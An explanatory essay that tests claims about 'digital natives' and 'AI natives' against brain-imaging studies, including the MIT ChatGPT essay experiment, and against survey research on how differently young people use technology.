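# Digital natives and AI natives: why the first claim failed its tests, and what that says about the second

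## What was claimed of digital natives, and what is now claimed of AI natives

The American writer and game designer Marc Prensky made the term "digital native" famous in 2001. He meant a person who thinks, learns and uses technology differently from older people because they were born into a world of computers. He called older people, who met digital technology later in life, digital immigrants. By analogy, an AI native is a person who thinks or behaves differently because they grew up with artificial intelligence, which in practice mostly means chatbots such as ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

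People have made nearly the same claim about digital natives and AI natives, that children who grow up surrounded by a new technology develop minds different in kind from their parents' minds. Prensky made both versions. Researchers spent two decades testing what he had said about computers, and most of it failed. The claim about AI has been around for only about four years, and the children it could best be tested on are still small. Each claim also combines several assertions that could be true or false separately, so it matters exactly what people said.

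### Natives, immigrants and accents

In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, Prensky (2001) argued that American education was declining most basically because students had changed, and that everybody ignored this. He considered the change bigger than new slang or clothes and called it a "singularity", an event after which there is no going back. By his figures, the average college graduate had spent under 5,000 hours reading, over 10,000 playing video games and 20,000 watching television. From this he concluded that students now "think and process information fundamentally differently from their predecessors".

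He thought it "very likely" that students' brains had physically changed, and left the evidence for that to a second essay two months later. He said "with certainty" that their thinking patterns had changed, whether or not their brains had, though the first essay reports no test of anyone's thinking.

Prensky's argument rests on a metaphor. He calls students "native speakers" of the digital language. Their elders learned it late and speak it with an accent, which shows when they print out an email to read it or phone to ask whether it arrived. The metaphor implies that the difference between young and old should last, because accents do. It also implies that people are natives because of when they first encountered the technology, however much practice comes later. On Prensky's terms, a fifty-year-old programmer who has worked with computers since university remains an immigrant, while a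 teenager who seldom touches a computer is a native.

Prensky wrote that digital natives like to get information fast, do several things at once, look at graphics before text, jump about instead of going in order, and prefer games to "serious" work. He concluded that teachers who spoke the old, pre-digital language were "the single biggest problem facing education today". He wanted them to teach faster and less step by step, and to add "Future" content, such as software, robotics and their ethics, to "Legacy" content, such as reading and arithmetic. He thought computer games were the best way to teach all of it, even classical philosophy or the Holocaust. His longest example was a shooting game, made by his own company, that taught engineers to use design software.

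### Who counted as a digital native

Prensky gave no birth year, but he wrote of students from kindergarten through college, which in 2001 meant people born between about 1979 and 1996. *The 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett, Maton and Kervin, 2008), a critical review of the idea, put the generation at roughly 1980 to 1994. That range leaves out one of Prensky's own examples, a kindergarten pupil who said "Www.hungry.com" at lunchtime and who must have been born around 1995.

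Other writers had already named much the same people. Don Tapscott, a Canadian business author, introduced the "Net Generation" in a 1997 book, after watching his two children use computers and video recorders with apparent ease. In the sequel, *Grown Up Digital* (2008), he described this generation, born from 1977 to 1997, as "smarter, quicker, and more tolerant of diversity" than those before it, and expected schools, businesses and politics to adapt to its way of doing things. The social researchers Neil Howe and William Strauss preferred "millennials", whom they described as optimistic team players with a talent for technology. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, later defined millennials as people born from 1981 to 1996, according to Crooked Timber's *Pew quits the generation game* (2023). The Australian firm McCrindle (2021) uses the name Generation Y for people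 born from 1980 to 1994.

So a person born in 1978 is both a member of the Net Generation and a digital immigrant. Every generation has fuzzy edges, but this overlap should matter because the claim is that the two groups have different kinds of minds.

### The AI version, hopeful and alarmed

Prensky applied his metaphor to AI almost unchanged. In a January 2024 interview (Demir, 2024, *Interview with Marc Prensky on Digital Natives and AI Natives*), he said that growing up with a tool is like learning a first language, and that the next generation would be native to generative AI. Everyone else, including him, would be an immigrant again. He acknowledged that "framings are never necessarily true, but they can be useful." He also expected "quantum natives" to come next.

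By April 2025 Prensky had gone further. In *Evolution Before Our Eyes*, his last essay before his death, Prensky (2025) announced that "a new kind of human is arising", though he added "if indeed it is" when describing how far the change had gone. A father had told Prensky that his three-year-old would rather talk to ChatGPT than to him. Prensky advised the father to give the child a phone for intellectual discussion and provide the hugs himself.

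Other hopeful claims are about work. In December 2025, *Gen Z founder on ‘AI anxiety’ and being pigeonholed as generation shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a talk by Kiara Nirghin, the 24-year-old co-founder of an AI company. She said her generation was not adopting AI but "growing up fluent in AI". She argued that because software agents now do hours of menial work for people, the young can think "deeper" about what remains. An undated column in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, *The AI-Native Generation Is Upon Us*, calls digital natives "old news". It predicts that AI natives will be efficient, creative and strategic, provided somebody teaches them to distrust what they see online, and that they will change jobs less often.

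The alarmed version has the same starting point. *We lost our kids to social media. Now AI wants their minds* (Dhawan, November 2025), a commentary in Fortune, describes a six-year-old who says of ChatGPT that "it knows everything". Dhawan, who writes and advises on leadership, warned that "the generation raised on AI won't just think differently; they'll lead differently", because children are learning to outsource thought before practising it. In China, Wang Xiaowei, a professor at Renmin University, made a similar prediction in Huxiu's *我的10后孩子，是不会提问的一代人？* (June 2026), whose title asks whether children born in the 2010s are a generation that cannot ask questions. He said that people born in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s had to look for answers and put up with the boredom of looking, while a child who gets every answer at once may never learn to stay puzzled.

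Westerbeek (2026), in *How AI is rewiring the human brain*, traced five generations from the baby boomers to today's children and saw a widening gap between people who learned to think without AI and people who depend on it. In a summary for Springer Nature Communities, he wrote that the young are no less intelligent but risk becoming less practised at sustained attention, memory and tolerating ambiguity.

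Nirghin and Dhawan both describe young people handing mental work to a machine, a habit that psychologists call cognitive offloading. They disagree about whether this frees the mind, as Nirghin thinks, or starves it, as Dhawan thinks. But both assume that a whole generation is becoming different, and if it is not, both are wrong. Admirers and critics of the generation that grew up with computers made the same assumption. Tapscott's admiring book opens with a list of other people's complaints, among them Mark Bauerlein's *The Dumbest Generation*.

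Some writers remember how the earlier idea fared. The educational technology writer Stephen Downes quoted a colleague's joke that children born in the age of AI were presumably "going to grow gills or something". Stunlaw's *Generation Vector* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that research has repeatedly contested Prensky's claim, but argues that the young people of the AI era face "something more challenging" than a deeper familiarity with screens. Westerbeek offers the best reason for thinking so, which is that older tools helped people search for knowledge, while generative AI increasingly replaces the search with an answer. Someone using a search engine still has to read and compare the pages it returns, but a chatbot can return the finished paragraph. This is a real difference between the technologies, but it may not produce a difference between generations.

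### Who counts as an AI native

The birth years given for AI natives vary even more widely than those given for digital natives. In July 2023, analysts at Bank of America described a "Gen A" born from 2012 to the mid-2020s, for whom AI assistants would be the norm, as reported by Fortune (2023). Matt Britton, a consultant on consumer trends, calls those born from 2010 to 2025 the first truly AI-native generation, according to his speakers' agency WWSG. The Week's *Meet Gen Beta* (2025) reserves the term "true AI natives" for children born from 2025 to 2039, most of whom have not been born yet. Those dates match those in McCrindle's *Welcome Gen Beta*, which assigns a new Greek letter every fifteen years.

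Employers are already meeting AI natives. Babson Thought & Action's *The Class of ChatGPT*, from an American business college, uses the term for the graduates of 2026. A New York financier used it for his 2025 summer interns, whose ideas impressed his colleagues until they probed them and found them shallow. The columnist who retold this in the Financial Times' *Humans still matter more than AI in finance* called it "one tiny anecdote".

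A typical graduate of 2026 was about eighteen when ChatGPT appeared, and Nirghin was about twenty-one. Under Prensky's rule, which classifies people by when they first encountered a technology, they are immigrants. In the Huxiu article, a younger girl, born in 2008, says hers is the last "non-AI generation" because she had a childhood without AI. Her view is the more convincing one if "growing up with" AI is taken literally. So hardly any observations of today's students or interns can be of AI natives in the strict sense.

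### Five steps

Bennett and colleagues found two claims in the talk of digital natives: that a distinct generation exists, and that education must change fundamentally to suit it. The first claim rested on two assumptions, that young people have sophisticated skills and that they have their own ways of learning. The argument has five steps once we include what those assumptions presuppose, and the argument about AI natives has the same five.

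1. Young people are more exposed to the technology than older people.
2. They use it in much the same way as one another.
3. Using it makes them skilled.
4. Using it changes how they think.
5. Schools, employers and parents must therefore change.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence, including the claim about exposure. An average of 10,000 hours of video games doesn't show whether young people use computers in similar ways, because the average is the same if every student plays for 10,000 hours or if half play for 20,000 and the rest never play. Dhawan's one statistic, the share of teenagers who use AI tools for schoolwork, has the same limit, because asking a chatbot to explain a proof and asking it to write the essay both count as use. Wang concedes that one can hardly generalise about the effects, since they depend on the tool and the child, even though he is describing a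 whole generation.

Even if everyone used the technology alike, they might not be good at it in the sense that matters, which is judging whether the information it returns is reliable. This evaluative skill differs from operational skill, the ability to work a device or program, such as opening a link or writing a prompt. Daily use gives plenty of practice at operating, but people practise judging only when they stop to do it, and a convenient product seldom makes them stop. Bennett and colleagues gave the example of a child who can look up computer game cheats online but has not thereby learned to assess a website for a school project.

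People can also differ in skill without thinking differently, and the reverse. A fast typist is more skilled than a slow one, but nobody supposes that she reasons differently. Someone who lets a chatbot do all the reasoning might think differently after some years without having become skilled at anything. The alarmed version of the claim therefore doesn't depend on young people being skilled with AI, so a test showing that they use it badly would count against Nirghin's claim but not Dhawan's.

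The last step does not follow from the others, despite its "therefore". Prensky and Dhawan agree that AI is changing how children think, but Prensky wanted children to talk to chatbots as much and as early as possible, while Dhawan wants them to write before they prompt. Their shared premise cannot settle which of them is right, because a school may respond to a habit of mind by accommodating it or by working against it. The last step could also be true even if the others were false. A school might have good reason to teach about AI because jobs now involve it, even if AI has not changed how its pupils think.

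### Cohort, age, period and use

Even a proven difference between young and old could have several causes. A cohort is a group of people born in the same years, and a cohort effect is a lasting difference that comes from when they were born. For example, people who went to school before their country adopted the metric system may still think in pounds and miles at seventy. An age effect comes from how old people are now, and it passes. Teenagers stay up late and sleep until noon, as their parents once did, and most of them grow out of it. A period effect reaches people of all ages at about the same time, as when the 2020 lockdowns put both grandparents and toddlers on video calls. An effect of use comes from using something, regardless of when the user was born, just as guitar players grow calluses whether they start at fifteen or sixty.

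Young Americans are more likely than their elders to want the government to do more. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* raises the question of whether this is an enduring trait of their generation or a result of their stage of life. A survey taken on a single date can't distinguish between these explanations, a problem pollsters face constantly.

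A sixteen-year-old who asks a chatbot to outline her history essay may do it because she is sixteen and has homework, in which case she will stop when she no longer has any. Or she may do it because it is 2026 and everybody, including her teacher, asks chatbots for outlines. If she has done it for two years and can no longer plan an essay alone, that is an effect of use, and it could happen to her father too. Prensky, the original digital immigrant, describes an effect of use in his last essay, though he does not present it as one. He had ChatGPT draft a thousand questions for an app and had an "epiphany" that he was now "extended". The girl is a native only if she still thinks differently at forty because of the year she was born, in a way that people who took up the same tools later do not.

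## Brain evidence: the argument from plasticity and the recordings made since

If growing up with a technology permanently changed how people think, the change should leave a trace in their brains. Prensky was nearly sure it did. In 2001 he had no recordings of the brains he was writing about, so he argued from studies of animals, musicians and blind readers. Researchers have since scanned older people searching the web and thousands of children who spend different amounts of time on screens. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the brain activity of students writing essays with ChatGPT. None of these studies compares one generation with another, though many people have read them as if they did.

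### From rats to video games

In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants Part 2*, Prensky (2001) tried to supply the evidence his first essay had promised. He drew mainly on neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change with experience at any age.

1. Experience changes the brain, and goes on changing it throughout life.
2. Such change takes many hours of sharply focused attention.
3. Today's children have spent that many hours on video games.
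4. So their brains probably differ from the brains of people who grew up without them.

To show that experience changes the brain, he listed a varied set of studies. Rats living in "enriched" surroundings developed thicker sensory areas of the brain than rats in bare ones, in as little as two weeks. When researchers rerouted the nerves of ferrets so that signals from the eyes arrived where signals from the ears normally go, the ferrets' brains adapted. Blind people reading Braille used "visual" areas of the brain. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, was about 5 per cent larger in musicians than in people who did not play.

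Prensky's example for the hours of attention was Fast ForWord, a commercial training program for children with language and reading difficulties. It required 100 minutes a day, five days a week, for five to ten weeks, or about 42 to 83 hours in total. He asked what else children did for hours with that kind of concentration, and his answer was video games.

Neuroscientists don't dispute that practice changes brains. But Prensky's argument requires brains to be easy to change in children and hard to change in adults, and the evidence he collected shows that adult brains change. The musicians he lists differ from non-musicians of their own generation because they practised. If the brain goes on changing throughout life, an accountant who spends her forties at a computer should change as well, and Prensky's reason for calling her an immigrant no longer holds.

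The studies also concern particular tasks. Practising an instrument changes the parts of the brain used to play it. By analogy, 10,000 hours of video games should change whatever the games exercise, perhaps quick reactions to things on a screen. Prensky drew a much broader conclusion, that children now had to learn history and philosophy in a different way, and findings about a musician's cerebellum don't support it.

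Prensky would have done better to argue from sensitive periods, the stretches of development when the brain is easier to change than it will be later. His metaphor of native speakers depends on them, and he came close to the idea when he mentioned research suggesting that a language learned late in life occupies a different place in the brain from one learned in childhood. Sensitive periods are real, as Miller, Mills and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impact of digital screen media activity on functional brain organization*. The brain is especially open to change while it prunes its connections down to adult levels. The timing varies by region, with short windows in areas that process vision and longer ones in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control. But few studies have definitively shown such changes at the level of cells in developing human brains, and those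 mostly concern perception. Nobody had found a sensitive period for what computers teach, and Prensky didn't propose one.

He conceded that nobody had "directly observed" the brains of digital natives to see whether they were different, but he thought the indirect evidence was extremely strong. It was strong evidence that brains change, but it did not show whether the brains of people born after 1980 had changed in ways that their parents' brains had not.

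### Forty messages a day

Prensky's claim about children's hours depends on figures he worked out in a footnote. He offered them as "order of magnitude" estimates that would vary from person to person, but people went on repeating the results without the calculations behind them.

He assumed that young people sent and received 40 emails and instant messages a day for 15 years, which gives 219,000. But a student who left college in 2001 would have had to start in 1986, at about the age of seven, when hardly any household had email. The first popular instant messaging programs were not released until ten years later. Video games at 1.8 hours a day for 15 years come to 9,855 hours, but the essay has "over 10,000". The essay also has "over 500,000" television commercials, while the calculation in its footnote gives 433,620.

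Prensky based the reading figure on the website of one voracious reader, who listed every book he had read, about 1,300 by the end of college. At 200 pages a book and 400 words a page, that makes 104 million words, but the footnote has 10,400,000,000, a hundred times too many. Prensky evidently used the correct total to calculate the hours, since he arrived at 4,333, which is how long 104 million words take at 400 words a minute. He rounded this up to a ceiling of 5,000 hours.

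The misprint is harmless, but the comparison is misleading. The games figure is extrapolated from an average child, the messages figure is a guess, and the reading figure comes from one exceptional man and counts only books. A child who exchanged 219,000 messages would have read a good deal in doing so, but the reading figure doesn't include any of it.

The essay opens with a quotation, "Different kinds of experiences lead to different brain structures", which Prensky credits to Dr Bruce D. Berry of Baylor College of Medicine. He almost certainly meant Bruce D. Perry, a psychiatrist who worked at Baylor and is known for his research on how abuse and neglect affect young children. If so, the error matters because it hides the quotation's link to research on severe early experiences. Miller and colleagues list early deprivation and chronic stress among the influences with strong evidence of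 an effect on children's development, but they found little evidence for screens. The quotation is plainly true of neglected infants, but that doesn't tell us much about teenagers who play video games.

### Older people searching the web

The first well-known brain scans of internet users appeared eight years after Prensky's essays, and everyone scanned was old enough to be a digital immigrant. In *Your Brain on Google* (2009), Small and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied 24 people aged 55 to 76. Half had hardly used a search engine and half had used one a lot, but the two groups were similar in age and education. The team scanned them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are more active during a task.

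The experienced group and the novices showed similar brain activity while reading text laid out like a book. While searching the web, the experienced group also used regions involved in decisions and complex reasoning. Their activity covered 21,782 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, compared with 8,646 in the novices.

Birth year can't explain this difference, because the groups were about the same age. Experience might explain it, but so might whatever led some people in their sixties to take up searching and others not to, and a study that scans people once can't separate the two. Gary Small, the psychiatrist who led the work, suggested that the novices had not yet grasped how to search. In UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds that searching the Internet increases brain function*, he said that with more time online they might show the same pattern as the experienced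 group.

Small made a bolder claim in *Your iBrain*, an article he co-wrote for Scientific American, which says that the neural networks of digital natives "differ dramatically" from those of digital immigrants. The scans it describes are of six people, three novices in their mid-fifties and sixties and three experienced computer users of comparable age. At first, only the experienced users showed much activity in a region at the front of the brain while searching. After everyone had practised for an hour a day for five days, the same region had become active in the novices, who, according to the article, had "already rewired their brains".

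A study of six people cannot establish much, but if the result is right, it counts against the claim about digital natives, because people born around the middle of the twentieth century acquired the supposedly native pattern in five hours. *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines* describes a similar effect of internet use in 31 participants. After practicing searches for a short period, they showed more activity in parts of the frontal lobes when they faced new questions, and they reported a stronger urge to look things up.

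The press had already started to exaggerate the findings from the 24 older adults. In *Does Google Make Us Smarter?*, a writer in the Georgetown University journal gnovis cited the coverage in complaining that journalists polish brain research until it barely resembles the original paper. The headline of UCLA's own press release, which claimed that searching "increases brain function", probably encouraged the exaggeration.

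### Thousands of children

Much better data came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which has followed almost 11,900 American children since they were nine or ten. Researchers at 21 sites scan the children's brains every two years and ask the children and their parents about screen use. The children were born around 2007, so they count as digital natives by almost any definition.

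Miller and colleagues used these data to test whether screen use is associated with differences in how brain regions work together. They looked at scans of children lying still, which show the regions whose activity rises and falls together. The journal accepted their plan in March 2019, before they did the analysis. This matters because brain scans can be analysed in many ways, and with enough attempts one of them will produce a result. They predicted that screen use would be related to how the brain is organised and that heavy users would show patterns associated with poorer functioning, but neither prediction held. A further analysis, which they had not planned in advance, found no detectable effect of screen use on how the children's brains matured over two years.

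Miller and colleagues had decided beforehand to disregard effects below 0.2, the size psychologists conventionally call small, so their null result doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Nivins, Sauce and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term impact of digital media on brain development in children*, set a stricter limit of 0.05 a year and followed the children for longer. They began with 6,469 children and measured the surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the size of two deeper structures. They also accounted for family background and genes associated with cognitive performance.

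Over four years, neither social media, television nor video games altered the development of the cortex. The team had expected games to enlarge it. Heavy users of social media ended up with a very slightly smaller cerebellum, by 0.03 on the same kind of scale, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Children who played more video games had slightly more growth in the cerebellum. The team considered both differences too small to matter, though the trend among heavy social media users seemed to steepen towards the end, when only 1,697 children remained in the sample.

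A single scan of these children could have been misleading. Those who played more games had a slightly smaller cortical surface on average, but their cortex did not develop differently over the four years. One would expect this if the children already differed before the study began. Family background was more strongly associated with cortical surface than any kind of screen use was.

Other analyses of the same children have found more. In *Screen Time Is Associated with Altered Neural Maturation* (2026), Atalay, Newman and Druzgal examined 4,554 of them, 2,666 with scans at both ages. Screen time was not associated with the density of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, in any of 13 regions. But they found associations in eight regions using a finer technique, which estimates how much of the tissue's water lies inside nerve fibres, inside cells or between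 them. They suggest that screens may speed up development in areas that process reward and slow some aspects of it in areas that support self-control.

This is the best recent evidence linking screens to differences in children's brains, but it doesn't establish that screens caused them. Parents reported the hours, and the study averaged their reports from both visits, so it can't show whether the screen time came before the change in the brain. The analysis didn't include sleep or mental health. It also added television, games, texting and video calls together, so an hour of watching films with a grandmother counted the same as an hour of scrolling alone at midnight. The paper calls for experiments that change how much time children spend on screens.

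Two analyses from 2025 link screen time to symptoms as well as to brain differences. *Association of screen time with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms and their development* drew on about 10,000 of the children. Those with more screen time at nine or ten had more ADHD symptoms two years later, and smaller cortical volume partly accounted for the link, according to Neuroscience News' *Screen Time in Tweens Predicts ADHD, Slower Brain Growth*. A University of Pittsburgh team followed 976 children and found that each extra hour of daily screen time was associated with a 0.12-point rise on a depression scale, as reported in HealthDay's *Late childhood screen time may lead to developmental changes in brain*. The team suspected that lost sleep partly explained this, in which case staying up late for other reasons might have the same effect.

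All these children belong to one cohort, so comparing them can't show how digital natives differ from their parents. But it can test Prensky's mechanism. If hours of gaming remake the brain, children who play a lot should develop differently from children who seldom play. At the start of the study the children averaged only about an hour of video games a day, with wide variation, so many must have played very little. This weakens the objection that every modern child has had enough screen time to be transformed, which would hide the effect in a comparison of heavy and light users. The largest differences found between heavy and light players are small and disputed, and most concern attention, mood and self-control, while nobody has found the new kind of learner that Prensky described.

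### Essays written with ChatGPT

The most famous brain study of AI so far is very small by comparison. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp, to record 54 people as they wrote essays. Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, eighteen could use a search engine, and eighteen had no tools. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. Eighteen then returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write unaided and the unaided writers got ChatGPT. The experiment lasted four months.

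"Your Brain on ChatGPT" focuses on connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. It reports that connectivity was strongest in the people writing unaided, weaker in those using a search engine and weakest in those using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users who wrote alone still showed reduced connectivity in two ranges of brain rhythm. The paper describes an accumulating "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort by using the tool has harmful effects later.

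Most of these results come from people doing different tasks. Someone writing alone has to find an argument and put it into sentences, while someone with a chatbot can read, choose and paste. It is not surprising that their brain activity differs, or that people have a better memory for sentences they composed than for sentences they accepted.

Only the fourth session bears on whether any effect lasted, and it is the weakest part of the study. It had eighteen participants across two conditions. The former ChatGPT users' reduced connectivity might reflect unfamiliarity with the task, because they were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the group without a tool had already done so three times. The participants also returned to topics they had written about before. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) points out that this practice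 alone could affect the results, and recommends adding participants who revisit a topic with the same tool as before.

Their other objections are more technical, and some are serious. They calculate that a study like this needs about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but even the more usual 80 per cent would require many more than the study's 54 participants. The MIT team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still come out positive by chance at the usual threshold. The team said it corrected for this where necessary, but did not explain the correction clearly enough for anyone to check.

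The critics also objected to how the team counted connections. A connection counted as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections did not necessarily have weak ones. In one range of brain rhythms, the ChatGPT users had more significant connections than the unaided writers. According to the results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the fourth session, but according to the discussion, the other group did.

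The critics also see a problem with the idea of cognitive debt itself. If relying on tools causes it, people who use a search engine should show some too, yet they quoted their essays as well as the unaided writers did. Perhaps search engines leave enough of the work to the writer, which would fit Westerbeek's distinction between finding pages and receiving an answer. But Stanković and colleagues are right that the experiment can't distinguish between that explanation and simpler ones, such as differences in attention or motivation. Nobody appears to have published a larger replication by late 2026. Experiments that test what people have learned once the chatbot is gone are more useful, because brain recordings can't measure that.

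The MIT researchers anticipated some of the misreading. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann answered "No!" to the question of whether AI makes people dumber, and asked journalists to avoid "brain rot", "harm", "damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". They said that peer review had only just begun and complained that many people had used chatbots to summarise the paper. Their request to journalists was reasonable, but the paper's abstract states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", which a journalist could understandably take as bad news.

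Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists urged caution as well. The claims grew anyway, with errors that made the experiment sound more thorough than it was. Andrew Chow wrote in TIME that the paper suggested these tools could harm learning "especially for younger users", although the experiment's three groups differed by tool, not age. Academic papers have misdescribed the experiment too. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) wrongly reports that it included a programming exercise and that every participant tried all three conditions. *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a writing tutor, describes an effect that persisted even when participants used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", though none of the three groups was set up that way.

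### The "AI-shaped brain"

The consultant Matt Britton applies the popular version of the claim to children born since 2010. In a passage of *Matt Britton's Keynotes on Gen Alpha* headed "The AI-Shaped Brain", he starts from the general fact that repeated experience shapes the developing brain, adds that these children have constant access to AI, and concludes that they are learning to think "in partnership with AI rather than independently". Elsewhere on the page he says that AI is "rewiring how they think", but he names no brain study.

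This is Prensky's argument with chatbots in place of video games, and it has the same gap. The heading is true in the sense that whatever children do shapes their brains, including football and piano lessons. The interesting claim would be that AI shapes brains in a particular way, permanently, and in most of a generation. By Britton's own figures, about half of these children use AI tools by the age of eight, so even the exposure is doubtful. The oldest of them were twelve when ChatGPT came out.

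The Inter-American Development Bank's *The Brain Science Every Educator (and Parent) Needs to Understand* (2026) is more careful and does cite research. Under a heading claiming that the brain of children and young people "is not the same", it combines a study of screen exposure in babies with the MIT essay experiment. The bank's advice, to teach children to read and write before handing those tasks to a machine, may well be good. But the MIT experiment, in which university students wrote essays over a few sessions, is poor evidence about a six-year-old learning to write, and the study of babies concerned screens, not AI.

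Reading, an example in the bank's article, is a better precedent than either study for the claim that AI will change the brain. People have no inborn circuits for reading, so learning it reorganises areas that evolved for recognising objects and understanding speech, over thousands of hours of practice. The large difference between literate and illiterate people is an effect of use. A child who grows up in a house full of books but never learns to read doesn't undergo the change, while an adult who learns late undergoes at least some of it.

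An escalator is a useful comparison. A person's legs work less on an escalator than on the stairs, and a recording of her muscles would show this, but it would not show whether her legs had become weaker. To find out, someone would have to measure her on the stairs before and after months of riding escalators, and compare her with people who had kept climbing. Even if she had become weaker, it would not follow that people born after the escalator was invented have weaker legs than their parents, who ride it too.

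Most of the MIT team's recordings are like measurements of legs on the escalator. It also isn't obvious whether more brain activity is better. Small's experienced searchers showed more activity than novices, which UCLA presented as a benefit. The MIT study found less connectivity with ChatGPT, which readers took as a loss. Miller and colleagues describe an earlier study of gaming among people aged 13 to 24. In that study, frequent gamers showed less activity than others on an easy memory task and more on a hard one, and they were better at keeping many items in mind. Less activity can mean that someone has stopped trying or has become good at something, and telling these apart requires testing what they can do.

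Comparing generations properly would require scans of people at the same age in different decades. Digital natives can't be compared with their parents this way, because fMRI dates from the early 1990s and nobody scanned the parents as children. A comparison may be possible for AI natives, though. The ABCD researchers scanned thousands of nine- and ten-year-olds several years before ChatGPT appeared, and researchers could scan children of the same age in the 2030s with the same methods. They would still have to separate any effect of AI from the effects of the pandemic, phones and everything else that changed in between.

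## Surveys: how differently young people use the same technology

Most of the researchers who doubted Prensky surveyed people about which devices they owned and how they used them, rather than scanning their brains. The answers bear on the first two steps of his argument, that young people are more exposed to the technology than their elders and that they use it in much the same way as each other. If the second step is wrong, it is hard to argue that a whole generation thinks in a new way, because many of its members seldom use the technology in the ways that were supposed to change their thinking.

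### What students did with their computers

Kvavik, Caruso and Morgan (2004) surveyed 4,374 students at 13 American institutions. According to Bennett and colleagues, 93.4 per cent of the students owned a computer, 82 per cent owned a mobile phone, and almost all used word processors, sent email and surfed the web for pleasure. So Prensky was right about exposure, at least for American students. But only about 21 per cent made their own content for the web, and many had weaker skills than his essays suggest.

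Kennedy and colleagues got similar results in Australia, where they surveyed more than 2,000 new university students in 2006 and found that 21 per cent kept a blog and 24 per cent used social networking. Only a minority of the students behaved as Prensky had described. *Let's Talk about Digital Learners in the Digital Era* (Gallardo-Echenique, Marqués-Molías and colleagues, 2015), a review of 127 publications, reports that the team also found no fundamental difference between digital natives and digital immigrants in which tools they used or how often. *Beyond the 'digital natives' debate* (Bennett and Maton, 2010) reports that in later interviews many students were unsure what blogs and wikis were.

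Some of these figures may have gone out of date almost at once. By 2009, about 73 per cent of American teenagers who were online used social networks, according to a Pew figure quoted in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The countries and ages differ, but a low figure for a new tool may mean only that the tool is new. Later surveys still didn't support the claim about making things. Bennett and Maton reviewed them and found that, apart from social networking, most activities associated with the newer, more participatory web were still minority pursuits.

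University students also tend to come from better-off families than other young people. Bennett and Maton noticed that differences by age, gender and social class seemed larger in studies of schoolchildren than in studies of university students. At one disadvantaged Australian primary school, as few as 5 per cent of the children in some classes had access to technology outside school. Surveys of university students therefore probably understate how much young people differ.

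Jones, Ramanau and colleagues surveyed first-year students at five English universities and described them as "a collection of minorities" in *Net generation or Digital Natives* (2010). A small minority made little use of some technologies, while larger minorities used new ones a great deal, often in ways that Prensky and Tapscott had not predicted. Use differed strongly by age, but the students born after 1983 varied so much among themselves that Jones and colleagues thought it far too simple to call them a single generation.

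The idea of the digital native fits even fewer people outside rich countries. Brown and Czerniewicz surveyed 3,533 students at six South African institutions in 2007 and found that they seldom used the newer technologies. According to Gallardo-Echenique and colleagues, Brown and Czerniewicz concluded that being a digital native depended on experience, access and opportunity rather than age, and that the term suited only a small elite.

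### Helsper and Eynon's test

Surveys of students include few older people, so they are poor for comparing the young with the old. In *Digital natives*, Helsper and Eynon (2009) instead used the 2007 Oxford Internet Survey. Interviewers spoke face to face with 2,350 people in Britain aged 14 and over, of whom 1,578 used the internet.

Helsper and Eynon defined a digital native by behaviour rather than age, as someone who has many kinds of technology, feels confident using it, does other things while online, turns to the internet first for information and uses it for learning. They then looked at whether this behaviour was more common among the young, people who had been online for years, or people who used the internet for many purposes. They called the range of purposes breadth of use and measured it by counting how many of 12 kinds of activity, from shopping to checking facts, each person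 did online.

Young people did score higher on several measures. Among internet users, 87 per cent of those aged 14 to 17 multitasked, compared with 52 per cent of those aged 45 to 54. In the younger group, 82 per cent rated their own internet skills as good or excellent, compared with 49 per cent in the older group. The teenagers also had more kinds of device at home and turned to the internet first for more things. Helsper and Eynon acknowledged that these findings support Prensky in some respects.

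However, the survey doesn't support a border around 1980. People born in that year were 26 or 27 when it was conducted. The share who rated their skills highly fell gradually from 76 per cent at ages 18 to 24 to 72 per cent at 25 to 34 and 65 per cent at 35 to 44, then sharply to 49 per cent. The share who used the internet hardly changed between ages 25 and 54, then fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Many of the teachers whom Prensky called immigrants were under 55. Older users were ahead in some activities. For example, 71 per cent of users aged 35 to 44 managed money online, against 16 per cent of teenagers, presumably because teenagers had less money to manage.

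Helsper and Eynon also found a correlation of −0.17 between age and breadth of use, and of −0.20 between age and self-rated skill, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. So younger people did more things online and rated their skills higher, but the relationships are weak. Squaring the correlations shows that age accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in breadth and 4 per cent of the variation in self-rated skill.

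Age had almost no relationship with years of experience online (0.02). The web had been popular for only about a decade, so a teenager and her father could easily have started using it in the same year. Helsper and Eynon could therefore compare people of different ages who had equal experience.

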